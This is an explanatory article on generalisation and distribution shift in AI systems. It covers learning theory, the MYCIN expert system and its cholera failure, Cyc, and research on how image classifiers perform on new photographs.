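# How AI systems behave outside their rules and training data, and how a superintelligence would differ

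## What rules, training data and generalisation mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do work people associate with thinking, such as diagnosing an infection or answering a question in ordinary English. People often say that these programs are confined to the rules they were given or the data they were trained on, and that a superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, would not be. Whether either claim holds depends a good deal on what counts as a rule and what it means for a problem to be "outside" the training data. It is fairly easy to define a rule but much harder to define "outside".

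### Written rules and fitted behaviour

Older spam filters follow rules written by a programmer. One rule might move a message to the junk folder if it contains the word "lottery" and the sender is not in the address book. Anyone can read the program and find the line responsible for a decision. If no rule covers a message, the program follows the default the programmer chose, which is usually to let the message through.

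The builder of a neural network writes no such conditions. A network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers start with random weights, feed in a message that people have already labelled as spam or not spam, compare the output with the label, and adjust each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this with many thousands of messages. The final weights determine how the network sorts mail, but usually nobody can work out the method by reading them.

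Saying that the network "follows predefined rules" is therefore misleading. The computer does carry out fixed arithmetic, and people chose the network's layout and training procedure, but nobody defined in advance how a message relates to a verdict, which is what most people mean by a rule. The difference matters most on unfamiliar input. A network has no default and no gaps between conditions, so it returns an answer for any input in the right format, even a message in a language that never appeared in training. There may be no sign that the answer is a guess.

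### The distribution behind the examples

A system's training distribution is the range of inputs from which its training examples are drawn, together with how often each kind of input occurs. For the spam filter, it is roughly all the mail its first users receive, in which newsletters are common and invoices in Icelandic are rare. Generalisation means performing correctly on inputs that were not among the examples. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) observes that most machine-learning research assumes that the test inputs come from the same fixed distribution as the training examples. Under that assumption, if there are enough examples and the set of candidate rules is not too flexible, the error on the training examples is guaranteed to be close to the error on new ones.

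Outside the laboratory the assumption often fails. Ben-David and colleagues use the case of a filter that learned from the mail of existing users and then goes to a new user, whose mail has a distribution of its own. Any such difference between training and use is a distribution shift, and it can come about in quite different ways. The new user may receive other kinds of message, mostly in Portuguese, say, while agreeing with everyone else about what spam is. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, follow the usual terminology and call a change in the inputs a covariate shift. Alternatively, the new user receives the same sort of mail but wants the supermarket offers that everyone else marked as junk. Here the relation between the input and the right answer has changed, and the name for that is concept shift. (The survey *Reliable and Responsible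 Foundation Models* (2026) also lists label shift, in which only the proportions of the answers change, as when spam goes from a tenth of the mail to half of it.)

A filter that read Portuguese better would cope with the covariate shift. But however well it read messages, it would still need some information about this particular user to know that they like supermarket offers.

### Two curves through ten points

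A small example shows why good results on the training distribution leave so much open. Take ten data points, with x running from 0 to 9 and y equal to x each time. The straight line y = x passes through all of them. So does this curve:

y = x + 0.000001 × x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) … (x − 9)

At each of the ten points one of the brackets (or x itself) is zero, the long product vanishes, and the curve meets the line exactly. Between the points the two differ by less than 0.05 everywhere, so that fresh test points from the same range, measured with any ordinary amount of noise, would hardly tell them apart. Beyond the last point they separate fast:

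| x | Straight line | Other curve |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 13.6 |
| 11 | 11 | 50.9 |
| 12 | 12 | 251.5 |

Almost everyone would bet on the line, even though both curves fit the ten points perfectly. This preference comes from inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner choose one rule over others that fit its examples equally well.

Engineers can build such a preference in. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes a learner that may use very high powers of x but is penalised for each one, more heavily for higher powers. If the data fall on a straight line, the learner returns a straight line, because that fits with the smallest penalty. If the data bend, it can still use the higher powers. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, as opposed to a hard restriction that would allow only straight lines. In neural networks, much of the bias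 comes less deliberately, from the layout and the training procedure. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) notes that the standard method of adjusting weights seems to favour solutions that generalise well even when a network has more weights than examples, and that researchers do not fully understand why.

A bias can also be wrong. If the process behind the ten points followed the other curve, the learner biased towards straight lines would be off by about 240 at x = 12. A bias may also favour a shortcut, a rule that tracks the wrong feature but works on the training distribution.

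### What theory guarantees beyond the examples

The ten points leave the value at 12 open, and the no-free-lunch theorem generalises this observation. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compared any two learning algorithms, A and B, on inputs outside the training set. Loosely speaking, there are as many possible relations between input and answer for which A makes fewer errors as there are for which B does. Suppose, for example, that three inputs are missing from the training data and each has a yes-or-no answer, so there are eight possible sets of answers. Whatever a learner guesses, one set matches all three guesses, three sets match two, three match one, and one matches none, an average of one and a half right out of three. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, give the general version,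 that every learner averages 50% on unseen examples over all yes-or-no problems.

Researchers usually choose between algorithms by setting part of the data aside and keeping the one that does best on it. Wolpert gives the example of a researcher who instead keeps the one that does worst. Over all possible relations, this researcher would choose the better algorithm just as often.

The No Free Lunch theorem is a poor argument that today's systems must fail on anything new. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, rejects the idea that all problems are equally likely in the real world. He uses that even weighting as a mathematical tool, and concludes that an algorithm does well to the extent that it is aligned with the problems it actually meets. Goldblum and colleagues point out that nearly all the problems in the average are patternless, as if each answer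 were set by a coin toss, whereas real data are highly structured and neural networks lean towards simple patterns. They also separate the theorem from the failure of a particular trained model on odd inputs. The theorem does support the narrower conclusion that for every learner, including a superintelligent one, success beyond the examples always rests on some assumption that the examples did not supply.

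Once people are willing to assume something about how training and use are related, they can get a guarantee back. The best-known one is due to Ben-David and colleagues. Call the training setting the source and the new setting the target. Then

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

The source error is how often the trained rule goes wrong on the old kind of data. λ is the error of the best joint rule, the available rule whose error rates in the two settings have the lowest sum. The divergence compares how often two rules disagree on source data with how often they disagree on target data. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair of rules the learner could have produced. Ben-David and colleagues estimate it without any labels, in effect by training a classifier to tell old users' mail from the new user's. The more easily the classifier separates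 them, the larger the divergence.

The bound follows from adding three inequalities. First, the trained rule's error rate on the target is at most the best joint rule's error rate there plus the rate at which the two rules disagree there. Second, their disagreement rate on the target exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most half the divergence. Third, their disagreement rate on the source is at most the sum of their error rates there, because they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

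Suppose the filter gets 2% of the old users' mail wrong, half the divergence is 0.15, and the best joint rule has a combined error of 0.01. Then 0.02 + 0.15 + 0.01 = 0.18, so the filter will misjudge at most 18% of the new user's mail. (The published theorem adds another term because the divergence is estimated from a finite sample.) The bound doesn't predict the actual figure, which could be 17%, or could be 2%, the same as for the old users.

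As the two mailboxes grow apart, half the divergence approaches 1 and the ceiling passes 100%, so it no longer rules anything out. Nobody can compute λ without labels from the new user, so in practice people assume that it is small, which means assuming there has been no serious concept shift. Zhao (2026) similarly argues in *From Approximation to Emergence* that guarantees for ordinary generalisation can be valid but numerically loose for models that fit their training data exactly.

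Chen and Xia show that where the source distribution has no examples, the relation between input and answer is mathematically arbitrary, because any value is consistent with the source. They also show that earlier bounds, which compare the source's answers with the target's, are not well defined there. They instead pair target inputs with nearby source inputs and compare the answers across each pair. This method needs labelled examples from the target and a model whose output changes only gradually as the input changes. A system may still do very well outside its training distribution, but the training results alone cannot establish that it will.

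### Why "outside" is a matter of degree

When the input is a single number, it seems easy to tell whether it lies inside or outside the data. If the data points run from 0 to 9, predicting at 4.5 is interpolation and predicting at 12 is extrapolation. When the input has several numbers, "inside" usually means within the convex hull of the data, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points.

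Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that above about 100 dimensions a new point almost never falls inside the hull, so this definition doesn't work for the data that modern systems handle. This happens because the volume of a high-dimensional shape concentrates near its boundary, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) notes. In a ball of 100 dimensions, all but about 0.003% of the volume lies in the outermost tenth of the radius. For points spread evenly through such a ball, the limit formula that Balestriero and colleagues cite implies that it would take something like eleven trillion examples before new points would tend to land inside the hull. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has about a million training pictures, each with 150,528 dimensions in the form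 the three researchers used. They also looked at the 512 internal numbers that a trained network computes from each picture. When they kept 10 of these numbers, 90% of the test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures. With 20 it was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%.

By this definition, image classifiers extrapolate on almost every new photograph, including those they classify correctly. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that whether an image lies inside the convex hull of the training data does not predict how well a model performs on it.

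Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disagrees about what the networks are doing. He compressed the internal activity of small image networks and found that eight dimensions, sometimes four, were enough to keep their accuracy. In that compressed space, most test images lay inside the hull. But he too found that the hull was the wrong measure, because accuracy tracked how close a test image lay to the training images. The two papers are compatible on this point, which is probably the one to keep. The evidence comes from handwritten digits and very small photographs, however, so it may not carry over unchanged to language. The blogger shash42, in *Does "generalization" generalize?*, argues that generalisation in language models should also be treated as a continuous spectrum, with a misspelt question very near the training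 data and other requests much further away.

### The case of language models

A language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict text. In pretraining, they run it on an enormous collection of writing, including much of the public internet, and adjust its weights so that it gives more probability to the word or word fragment that comes next. They then usually train it further on examples of instructions carried out well, and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. The weights normally stay fixed after that, but if a user puts a few solved examples in the prompt, the model will often follow their pattern. Many current models also write a chain of thought, the intermediate steps before an answer, and each step becomes part of the input for the next.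 These methods make "training data" harder to define, because reinforcement learning also trains the model on its own attempts, some of which no person wrote, and a prompt can contain the manual for something that the pretraining data never included.

It is hard to establish that a question lies outside such a model's training distribution, and outsiders cannot inspect a closed model's training data at all. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" as an example of a question that may be unlikely in the training data. This seems an odd choice, because the riddle is old and has surely appeared in print many times, but nobody can check how likely it is without the data.

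One way around this is to train a model on known data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports training a model from scratch on TinyStories, a corpus of stories generated by GPT-4 that should contain no typing errors. Misspelt words are therefore almost guaranteed to fall outside the training distribution, but the model studied is only a toy model.

Researchers use proxies for the training data of commercial models. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) counted public code repositories tagged with the name of each programming language: 684,596 for Python, 2,028 for Brainfuck, a language with eight commands, and 11 for Shakespeare, in which programs take the form of a play. Sharma and Chopra gave five models the same 80 problems in different languages. The best models solved all 80 in Python. In the five rare languages, with the documentation in the prompt, the best result was 11.2%.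 Distance from the training data plausibly explains much of this gap, but the languages are also awkward by design (in one of them, only spaces, tabs and line breaks carry meaning), and repository counts cannot separate unfamiliarity from difficulty.

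## MYCIN, a medical program built from written rules

MYCIN was a program that researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and for meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain. Choosing an antibiotic was difficult because doctors often have to start treatment before the laboratory has identified the organism. MYCIN is one of the best-known expert systems, programs that hold specialists' knowledge in a form a computer can apply. Its knowledge consisted of written rules, which specialists in infectious disease stated and programmers typed in. No training procedure adjusted the rules afterwards.

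### From a goal back to the facts

MYCIN started with about 200 rules and grew to about 500. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* includes a typical one. If an organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and able to grow without oxygen, there is "suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*.

MYCIN applied its rules by backward chaining, starting from a goal and working back to the facts needed to reach it. Shortliffe traces the first few steps in *Details of the Consultation System*. The top rule said roughly that if some organism requires treatment, the program should list the drugs that might work and choose the best. To test the condition, the program searched for rules that conclude that an organism requires treatment, and found one about organisms that cause significant disease. It then searched for rules about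 significance. One of these classed an organism as probably significant if it came from a normally sterile part of the body. No rule could determine where a sample came from, so the program prompted the doctor for it. If the doctor did not know, MYCIN ignored the rule and tried others.

In van Melle's sample consultation, the patient was a 55-year-old man with a gram-negative rod in his blood. After about fifty questions, the program printed four likely identities for the organism and recommended gentamicin, a single drug that covers all four, at a dose calculated from his weight.

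To choose a drug, MYCIN started with a rule that listed drugs for each organism. The rule for *Pseudomonas*, for example, gave gentamicin a 0.96 probability and carbenicillin a 0.65 probability of working in a laboratory dish against a sample from Stanford Hospital. MYCIN then checked the leading drug for reasons not to give it to the patient, such as an allergy, and tried to keep the number of drugs small. Shortliffe notes that the program selected drugs only by the identity of the organisms, which is central to the cholera case below.

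### Certainty factors

Medical evidence is rarely conclusive, so MYCIN gave each conclusion a certainty factor, a number from −1 (ruled out) through 0 (no evidence either way) to 1 (certain). When it applied a rule, it multiplied the rule's own certainty factor by the lowest factor among the rule's conditions. Suppose a rule with a factor of 0.8 requires an organism to be gram-negative, a rod and aerobic. If the organism is certainly gram-negative (1.0), probably a rod (0.8) and perhaps aerobic (0.6), the rule gives its conclusion a factor of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

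When two rules supported the same conclusion with factors X and Y, the program combined them as X + Y × (1 − X). If one rule gives 0.6 for *Streptococcus* and another gives 0.4, the result is

0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.76

The first rule brings the confidence to 0.6, and the second closes 40% of the remaining gap to certainty. Applying the rules in the other order gives the same result.

MYCIN's certainty factors do not behave like probabilities. Ten rules at 0.2 each combine to give 0.89, even if all ten reflect the same underlying fact about the patient. *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* showed that the original definition of the factors was inconsistent with the formulas for combining them. A probabilistic reading also requires that, once it is known whether the patient has the infection, one finding does not make another more likely. Symptoms often fail to meet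 this condition.

MYCIN's way of combining evidence also caused practical problems. The program treated anything with a certainty of 0.2 or less as unknown. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by members of the project, describes how eight or nine rules could raise a hypothesis to 0.999. One contrary rule at 0.8 would then lower it to 0.199, and MYCIN would stop considering it. The team changed the formula for conflicting evidence in about 1977.

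MYCIN's advice seems to have depended much more on which rules it had than on the exact strength assigned to each. In 1979 William Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every rule's strength to 0, 0.5 or 1. The list of likely organisms changed in nine of the ten cases, but the recommended drugs changed in only three, probably because one antibiotic often covers many organisms.

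### The blinded evaluation

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, published in 1979 by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, had used the same ten cases to compare MYCIN with human doctors. The researchers asked a physician who did not know MYCIN's methods to pick difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records, with the requirement that they include bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. MYCIN, five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case.

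Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions, which they saw in random order and a standard format. They did not know that one of the prescribers was a computer program. A prescription counted as acceptable if the specialist rating it thought it was equivalent to their own or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to a majority (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
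|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists, average | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0 or 1 each |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

The best faculty specialist scored 62.5%, just two ratings out of 80 behind MYCIN. With ten cases, this is good evidence that the program was about as good as the specialists, but rather weak evidence that it was better. Scores were low all round partly because the evaluators disagreed with each other. In one case, four of them prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN had, while the other four wanted a second drug and marked MYCIN's answer unacceptable.

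In the tuberculosis case, five of the nine human prescriptions would not have treated the disease, while MYCIN recommended the right kind of drug. Yu and colleagues point out that a rare disease stays in the program once someone has entered it. So within its specialty, MYCIN could handle new patients, including unusual ones, without any training examples.

### McCarthy's cholera patient

In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, describes telling MYCIN that a patient had the cholera bacterium in his intestines. The program recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were up. Cholera causes severe diarrhoea, and the loss of fluid can kill the patient unless the fluid is replaced.

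MYCIN had made no error by its own standards. Given an organism, it looked up a sensible drug that works against it. But its rules referred to bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, and McCarthy observes that they could not refer to illness or death. MYCIN therefore could not conclude that this patient would die before the treatment finished.

Doctors came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was complete. If a user typed in the name of the new bacterium, the program replied "unrecognized response", so the doctor could see that it had failed. The doctor got no such warning with cholera, because that bacterium was on MYCIN's list and the advice looked like any other. McCarthy calls programs like this brittle, meaning that they are hard to extend beyond their designers' original scope and usually give no sign of having left it.

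How much this counts against MYCIN is debatable. Its builders intended it for blood infections and meningitis, and a doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea. McCarthy thought MYCIN did reasonably well as long as its user had common sense and understood its limits, and he was unsure whether the program needed common sense of its own. But some of the experts he consulted considered it usable only for experiments because it could not recognise its limitations. MYCIN had not gone into production use by then.

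### Why another rule doesn't settle it

Adding a rule that cholera patients need fluids would fix this case, but somebody has to notice the problem first.

The underlying difficulty is the qualification problem, which is that no list of exceptions to an everyday rule is ever complete. McCarthy's example, in the lecture's *Common Sense Reasoning* section, is the rule that birds can fly. Penguins and ostriches can't, nor can a bird that has lost certain feathers, and there may be exceptions to the exceptions. MYCIN already had some exceptions for drugs, such as a rule that excluded five antibiotics for patients with meningitis. But "give tetracycline for cholera" also assumes that the patient can swallow it, that the pharmacy's stock is genuine, that the patient will live long enough for it to work, and so on without any obvious end.

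Ordinary logic makes this worse, because adding a fact never cancels a conclusion that already follows. If "Tweety is a bird" implies "Tweety can fly", then adding the fact that Tweety is a penguin doesn't remove the conclusion. McCarthy developed a method called circumscription to address this. Roughly, the program assumes that the only exceptions are those its facts imply. A programmer can then add penguins as an exception without rewriting the rule about birds. But someone still has to supply the exceptions, and until someone adds kiwis, the program will conclude that a kiwi can fly.

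The frame problem is the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged. A more ambitious program might plan the care of a patient who has cholera and a broken wrist, using a rule that tetracycline kills cholera bacteria. After the first dose the wrist is still broken, but this doesn't follow from the rule, and in strict logic a fact about the patient before the dose implies nothing about him afterwards. The programmer would have to add a statement that tetracycline does not mend wrists. With 100 possible actions and 1,000 facts about the patient, the programmer might have to write close to 100,000 such statements.

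Having the program assume that everything stays the same unless a rule says otherwise works for the wrist, but it would be disastrous for the cholera patient, because the program would treat his fluid level as steady for two weeks. McCarthy complains in *Common Sense Knowledge*, another part of the lecture, that the systems he knew of described an event by the new situation that follows it. This left out processes that run at the same time, such as a drug killing bacteria while the patient dehydrates.

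MYCIN avoided the frame problem because it did not predict the effects of treatment. Its rules led directly from facts about the patient to a treatment, so a doctor could not ask it what would happen if he gave penicillin. The doctors who supplied the rules had considered these effects, but the rules contained only their conclusions.

### Cyc

One remedy for programs that fail because they lack knowledge about the world is to give them much more of it. Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project on this basis in 1984 at MCC, a research company in Austin, Texas. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, gave the brittleness of expert systems as a main reason for the project, along with the difficulty of getting knowledge into programs. They planned to build a large store of everyday knowledge over the next decade.

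Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) made the fuller case in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*. Edward Feigenbaum was a Stanford computer scientist and a leading advocate of expert systems. MYCIN's results support their Knowledge Principle, which holds that a program must know a great deal about its world to do a complex task well. Their Breadth Hypothesis holds that in unexpected situations, a program must be able to fall back on more general knowledge and draw analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields. A medical program built this way might have no rule about fluids in cholera, but it could still reason that people who lose a lot of water die, and that a drug can't help a patient who has already died.

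Cyc's staff entered statements that textbooks leave out because every reader already knows them. Lenat (1995) gives the examples that a person has to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, though half a table is not a table. Lenat expected that, with enough of these statements, Cyc would begin to learn by reading ordinary text and running its own experiments.

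Cyc did find some commercial use. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that the system flagged a possible case of insider dealing after it learned from an organisational chart that two people had once sat next to each other. It applied the common-sense rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. MYCIN lacked this sort of inference. But this rule, too, has an open list of exceptions. For example, one of the two might have worked nights.

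Lenat estimated in 1986 that Cyc would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years. Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the eventual total at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million over 40 years. Cyc never reached the point of learning for itself, and Liu concludes that the project failed. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, acknowledges that many people write Cyc off as a failure, but credits Lenat with being the first to try really hard to make this kind of AI work.

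Liu also complains of the secrecy of Cycorp, the company that took over the project, and says there is still no evidence of general intelligence in the system. Because of the secrecy, outsiders cannot easily tell how far Cyc got or where it stopped. Still, a 40-year trial counts heavily against the hope that people could write down enough common sense by hand. It is weaker evidence about whether a program could acquire the same knowledge some other way.

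### A failure without training data

The cholera advice was wrong because MYCIN's rules left out something that mattered. Distribution shift cannot explain the error, because nobody had trained MYCIN on a distribution of patients. Its drug probabilities did come from Stanford data, and a hospital with different resistant bacteria would have needed its own, but better figures for tetracycline would not have helped the cholera patient. In a program like MYCIN, an input is "outside" when the right answer depends on a consideration that nobody wrote down, even if every word of the input is familiar. A reader could at least find this gap by checking whether the 500 rules provide for a patient who dies during treatment.

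## Image classifiers shown new photographs

An image classifier has no written rules to check, so researchers look for where it fails by showing it new photographs. Most of this work uses ImageNet. In its standard test, a classifier sorts photographs into 1,000 categories such as "goldfish" or "throne". By 2015 the best neural networks made slightly fewer errors on this test than the one trained person whose score researchers usually quoted, with five guesses allowed per picture. The accuracies below are based on one guess per picture.

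### A second test made by the same recipe

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set as similar to the old one as they could. They took photographs uploaded in about the same years to Flickr, one of the original sources. They gave paid online workers the original instructions, and at least ten workers judged whether each picture showed its intended category. The share who said yes is the picture's selection frequency. For each category, the researchers chose ten new pictures whose selection frequencies matched those of the old ones.

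Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, with the best model dropping from 83% to 72%. The newest models lost slightly less than the old ones, though they should have lost the most if a decade of tuning had fitted the models to the particular pictures in the old test. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were a little harder. When they instead picked the pictures that workers agreed on most, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test.

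Much of the extra difficulty came from how the new photographs were matched to the old ones. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains this with two piles of coins, one of fair coins and one of coins that always land heads. If someone flips every coin ten times and matches the piles by their results, the few fair coins that land heads every time will be paired with rigged coins. In the same way, an unclear Flickr picture that happened to get generous workers could be matched with a clear picture from ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 workers and found an average selection frequency of 80.7% for the new set and 85.2% for the old. After they corrected for this mismatch, about 3.6 of the 11.7 percentage points in the average accuracy drop remained unexplained.

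Scoring was another problem, because a photograph of a desk may contain a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, but ImageNet accepts only one as the answer. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) rescored 315 models, accepting any valid label. The drops in accuracy on the new photographs shrank from 6–14 percentage points to 0–11, and 78 models lost less than one point. The rescoring may overcorrect, because the extra labels for the two test sets came from different annotation projects. Those labels give several valid answers for 48% of the new pictures and 16% of the old ones, whereas an earlier estimate from 1,000 pictures of each set gave 34.4% and 30%.

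There is still some reason to think the networks had a real weakness. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* reports that five trained people did equally well on the two test sets, while every model did worse on the new one. So even if careless matching made the new pictures less typical, this lowered only the models' accuracy.

### ObjectNet

People who upload a photograph of a chair usually show it upright, from the front and in a room where a chair belongs. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) wanted photographs that didn't follow these habits, so they asked 5,982 workers to photograph objects in their own homes. A program randomly chose the room, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations, then drew a box on the phone's screen so the worker could line up the object. The researchers checked 95,824 photographs and kept 50,000.

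The collection covers 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet categories. On those 113, six leading networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower than they had on ImageNet pictures. Seven people scored around 95% in a preliminary test, though they had the somewhat easier job of listing the objects in the scene.

The accuracy of one network, ResNet-152, differed by about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 15 between camera angles and 20 between rotations. When Barbu and colleagues kept only the favourable conditions, accuracy mostly returned to ImageNet levels. Training on a few ObjectNet pictures helped less than training on a few examples does for most datasets. Retraining the network's last layer on 16 pictures per category raised its accuracy from 29% to 45%, and using 64 raised it only to 50%.

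Some of the drop came from other objects in the photographs. *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet* (2020) recovered roughly 10 to 15 points by giving the networks only the part of the picture containing the object, but the remaining drop was large. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) used about 27,540 computer-generated pictures that each show one object, which removed clutter more thoroughly. The networks it tested lost 29.5 points on average when the object was in an unusual pose. The best network, which had trained on about 300 million pictures, lost 14.5 points.

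### How training settles on a shortcut

A network that recognises chairs only in living rooms has learned a shortcut. Training tends to produce shortcuts because of how it adjusts weights, and a classifier with two weights is enough to show this.

Suppose the classifier has to pick out cows using two inputs. One is +3 if the background is grass and −3 otherwise. The other is +1 if the outline looks like a cow's and −1 otherwise. The outline signal is weaker because outlines are harder to extract from a picture. In the training photographs, every cow stands on grass and nothing else does, so both inputs are positive for every cow and negative for everything else.

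1. Both weights start at zero, and the classifier gives every picture a 50% chance of being a cow. For a picture of a cow the error is 0.5.
2. The standard method changes each weight by the error times the input. With a step size of 1, the grass weight becomes 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and the outline weight becomes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
3. A cow on grass now scores 1.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 5, which corresponds to a probability of 99.3%. The error is about 75 times smaller than before, so the weights hardly move any more.
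4. A cow on a beach scores 1.5 × (−3) + 0.5 × 1 = −4, and the classifier gives it a 1.8% chance of being a cow.

More training on the same photographs doesn't help, because every later step also changes the two weights in the ratio of 3 to 1. Only photographs in which grass and outline point to different labels could correct the imbalance. Real networks build their own inputs in the early layers, and it is less obvious which features are easy for them to learn, but the same thing seems to happen. They tend to learn simple, strongly predictive features first, which leaves little error to make them learn others.

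Texture is one such feature, because a small patch of fur is enough to see it, while recognising a shape means combining patches from across the picture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) made pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. When people named one of the two objects, they chose the one matching the shape about 96% of the time, while ResNet-50, a widely used network, did so 22% of the time. The researchers then trained the same network on pictures whose textures they had replaced with those of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the answer. After this training, the network chose the shape 81% of the time. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the training pictures, and the network was capable of learning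 shape.

Shortcuts are harder to spot in medical images, where most people don't know what the right features look like. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. Its score was the chance that it ranked a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without, so guessing would score 0.5. The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

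Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at any lungs, scores 0.861. Zech and colleagues also trained a separate network to tell where an X-ray came from, and it correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 from NIH and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. When they scored the pneumonia network on each institution alone, where recognising the source is no help, it got 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The combined score of 0.931 had therefore overstated how well the network detected pneumonia, and Indiana was not an especially hard place for it.

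This doesn't quite prove that the pneumonia network used the source, since a different network identified it. To test the idea, the researchers drew new training sets with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both institutions had the same rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the pooled test. When one had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the network did better on the pooled test but not in Indiana. That is what one would expect from a network that learns to recognise the source when the source helps predict pneumonia. The Indiana figures are imprecise, as only 39 of the X-rays from there showed pneumonia. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* cites work that found a similar problem in some networks for detecting COVID-19, which looked accurate but relied on features unrelated to the disease and failed at new hospitals.

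### Accuracy on the line

Shortcuts might lead one to expect that a classifier's score on familiar pictures says little about its score on new ones. For many distribution shifts it says a great deal. Recht and colleagues found that a simple formula predicts a model's accuracy on their new ImageNet test from its accuracy on the old one:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that scores 70% on the old test should get about 57.5% on the new one, and a model that scores 75% should get about 63%. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for straight-line relationships like this between old and new accuracy in more than 3,000 trained models. For 219 ImageNet models, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in new accuracy, after rescaling the accuracies to stretch differences near 0% and 100%. Accuracy also closely followed a line for satellite photographs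 from later years and for animals caught on unfamiliar wildlife cameras. A larger network, longer training or more data of the same kind only moved a model along the line. Even methods much older than modern neural networks fell on the same line in several of the tests.

Nobody has fully explained this, but Recht and colleagues give a simple model that would produce it. Suppose each picture has a difficulty t and each classifier a skill s, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − t), where Φ is the curve that gives the share of a normal distribution below a given value. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the classifier's accuracy on it is

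Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

The rescaling just mentioned undoes Φ, so the rescaled accuracy rises linearly with s. This holds for both test sets, so plotting the classifiers' rescaled accuracies on one set against those on the other gives a straight line. The model assumes that every classifier finds the same pictures hard. A classifier that uses a shortcut the others don't will fall off the line.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) defines a model's effective robustness as its accuracy on the new test minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its score on the old test. The models at 70% and 75% above both have an effective robustness of zero, even though the second does better on new pictures. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Methods that made models resistant to artificial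 changes, such as added noise, mostly gave no effective robustness to natural changes. The main exception was training on larger and more varied collections of pictures, but in 2020 this still left most of the gap in accuracy between the old and new tests.

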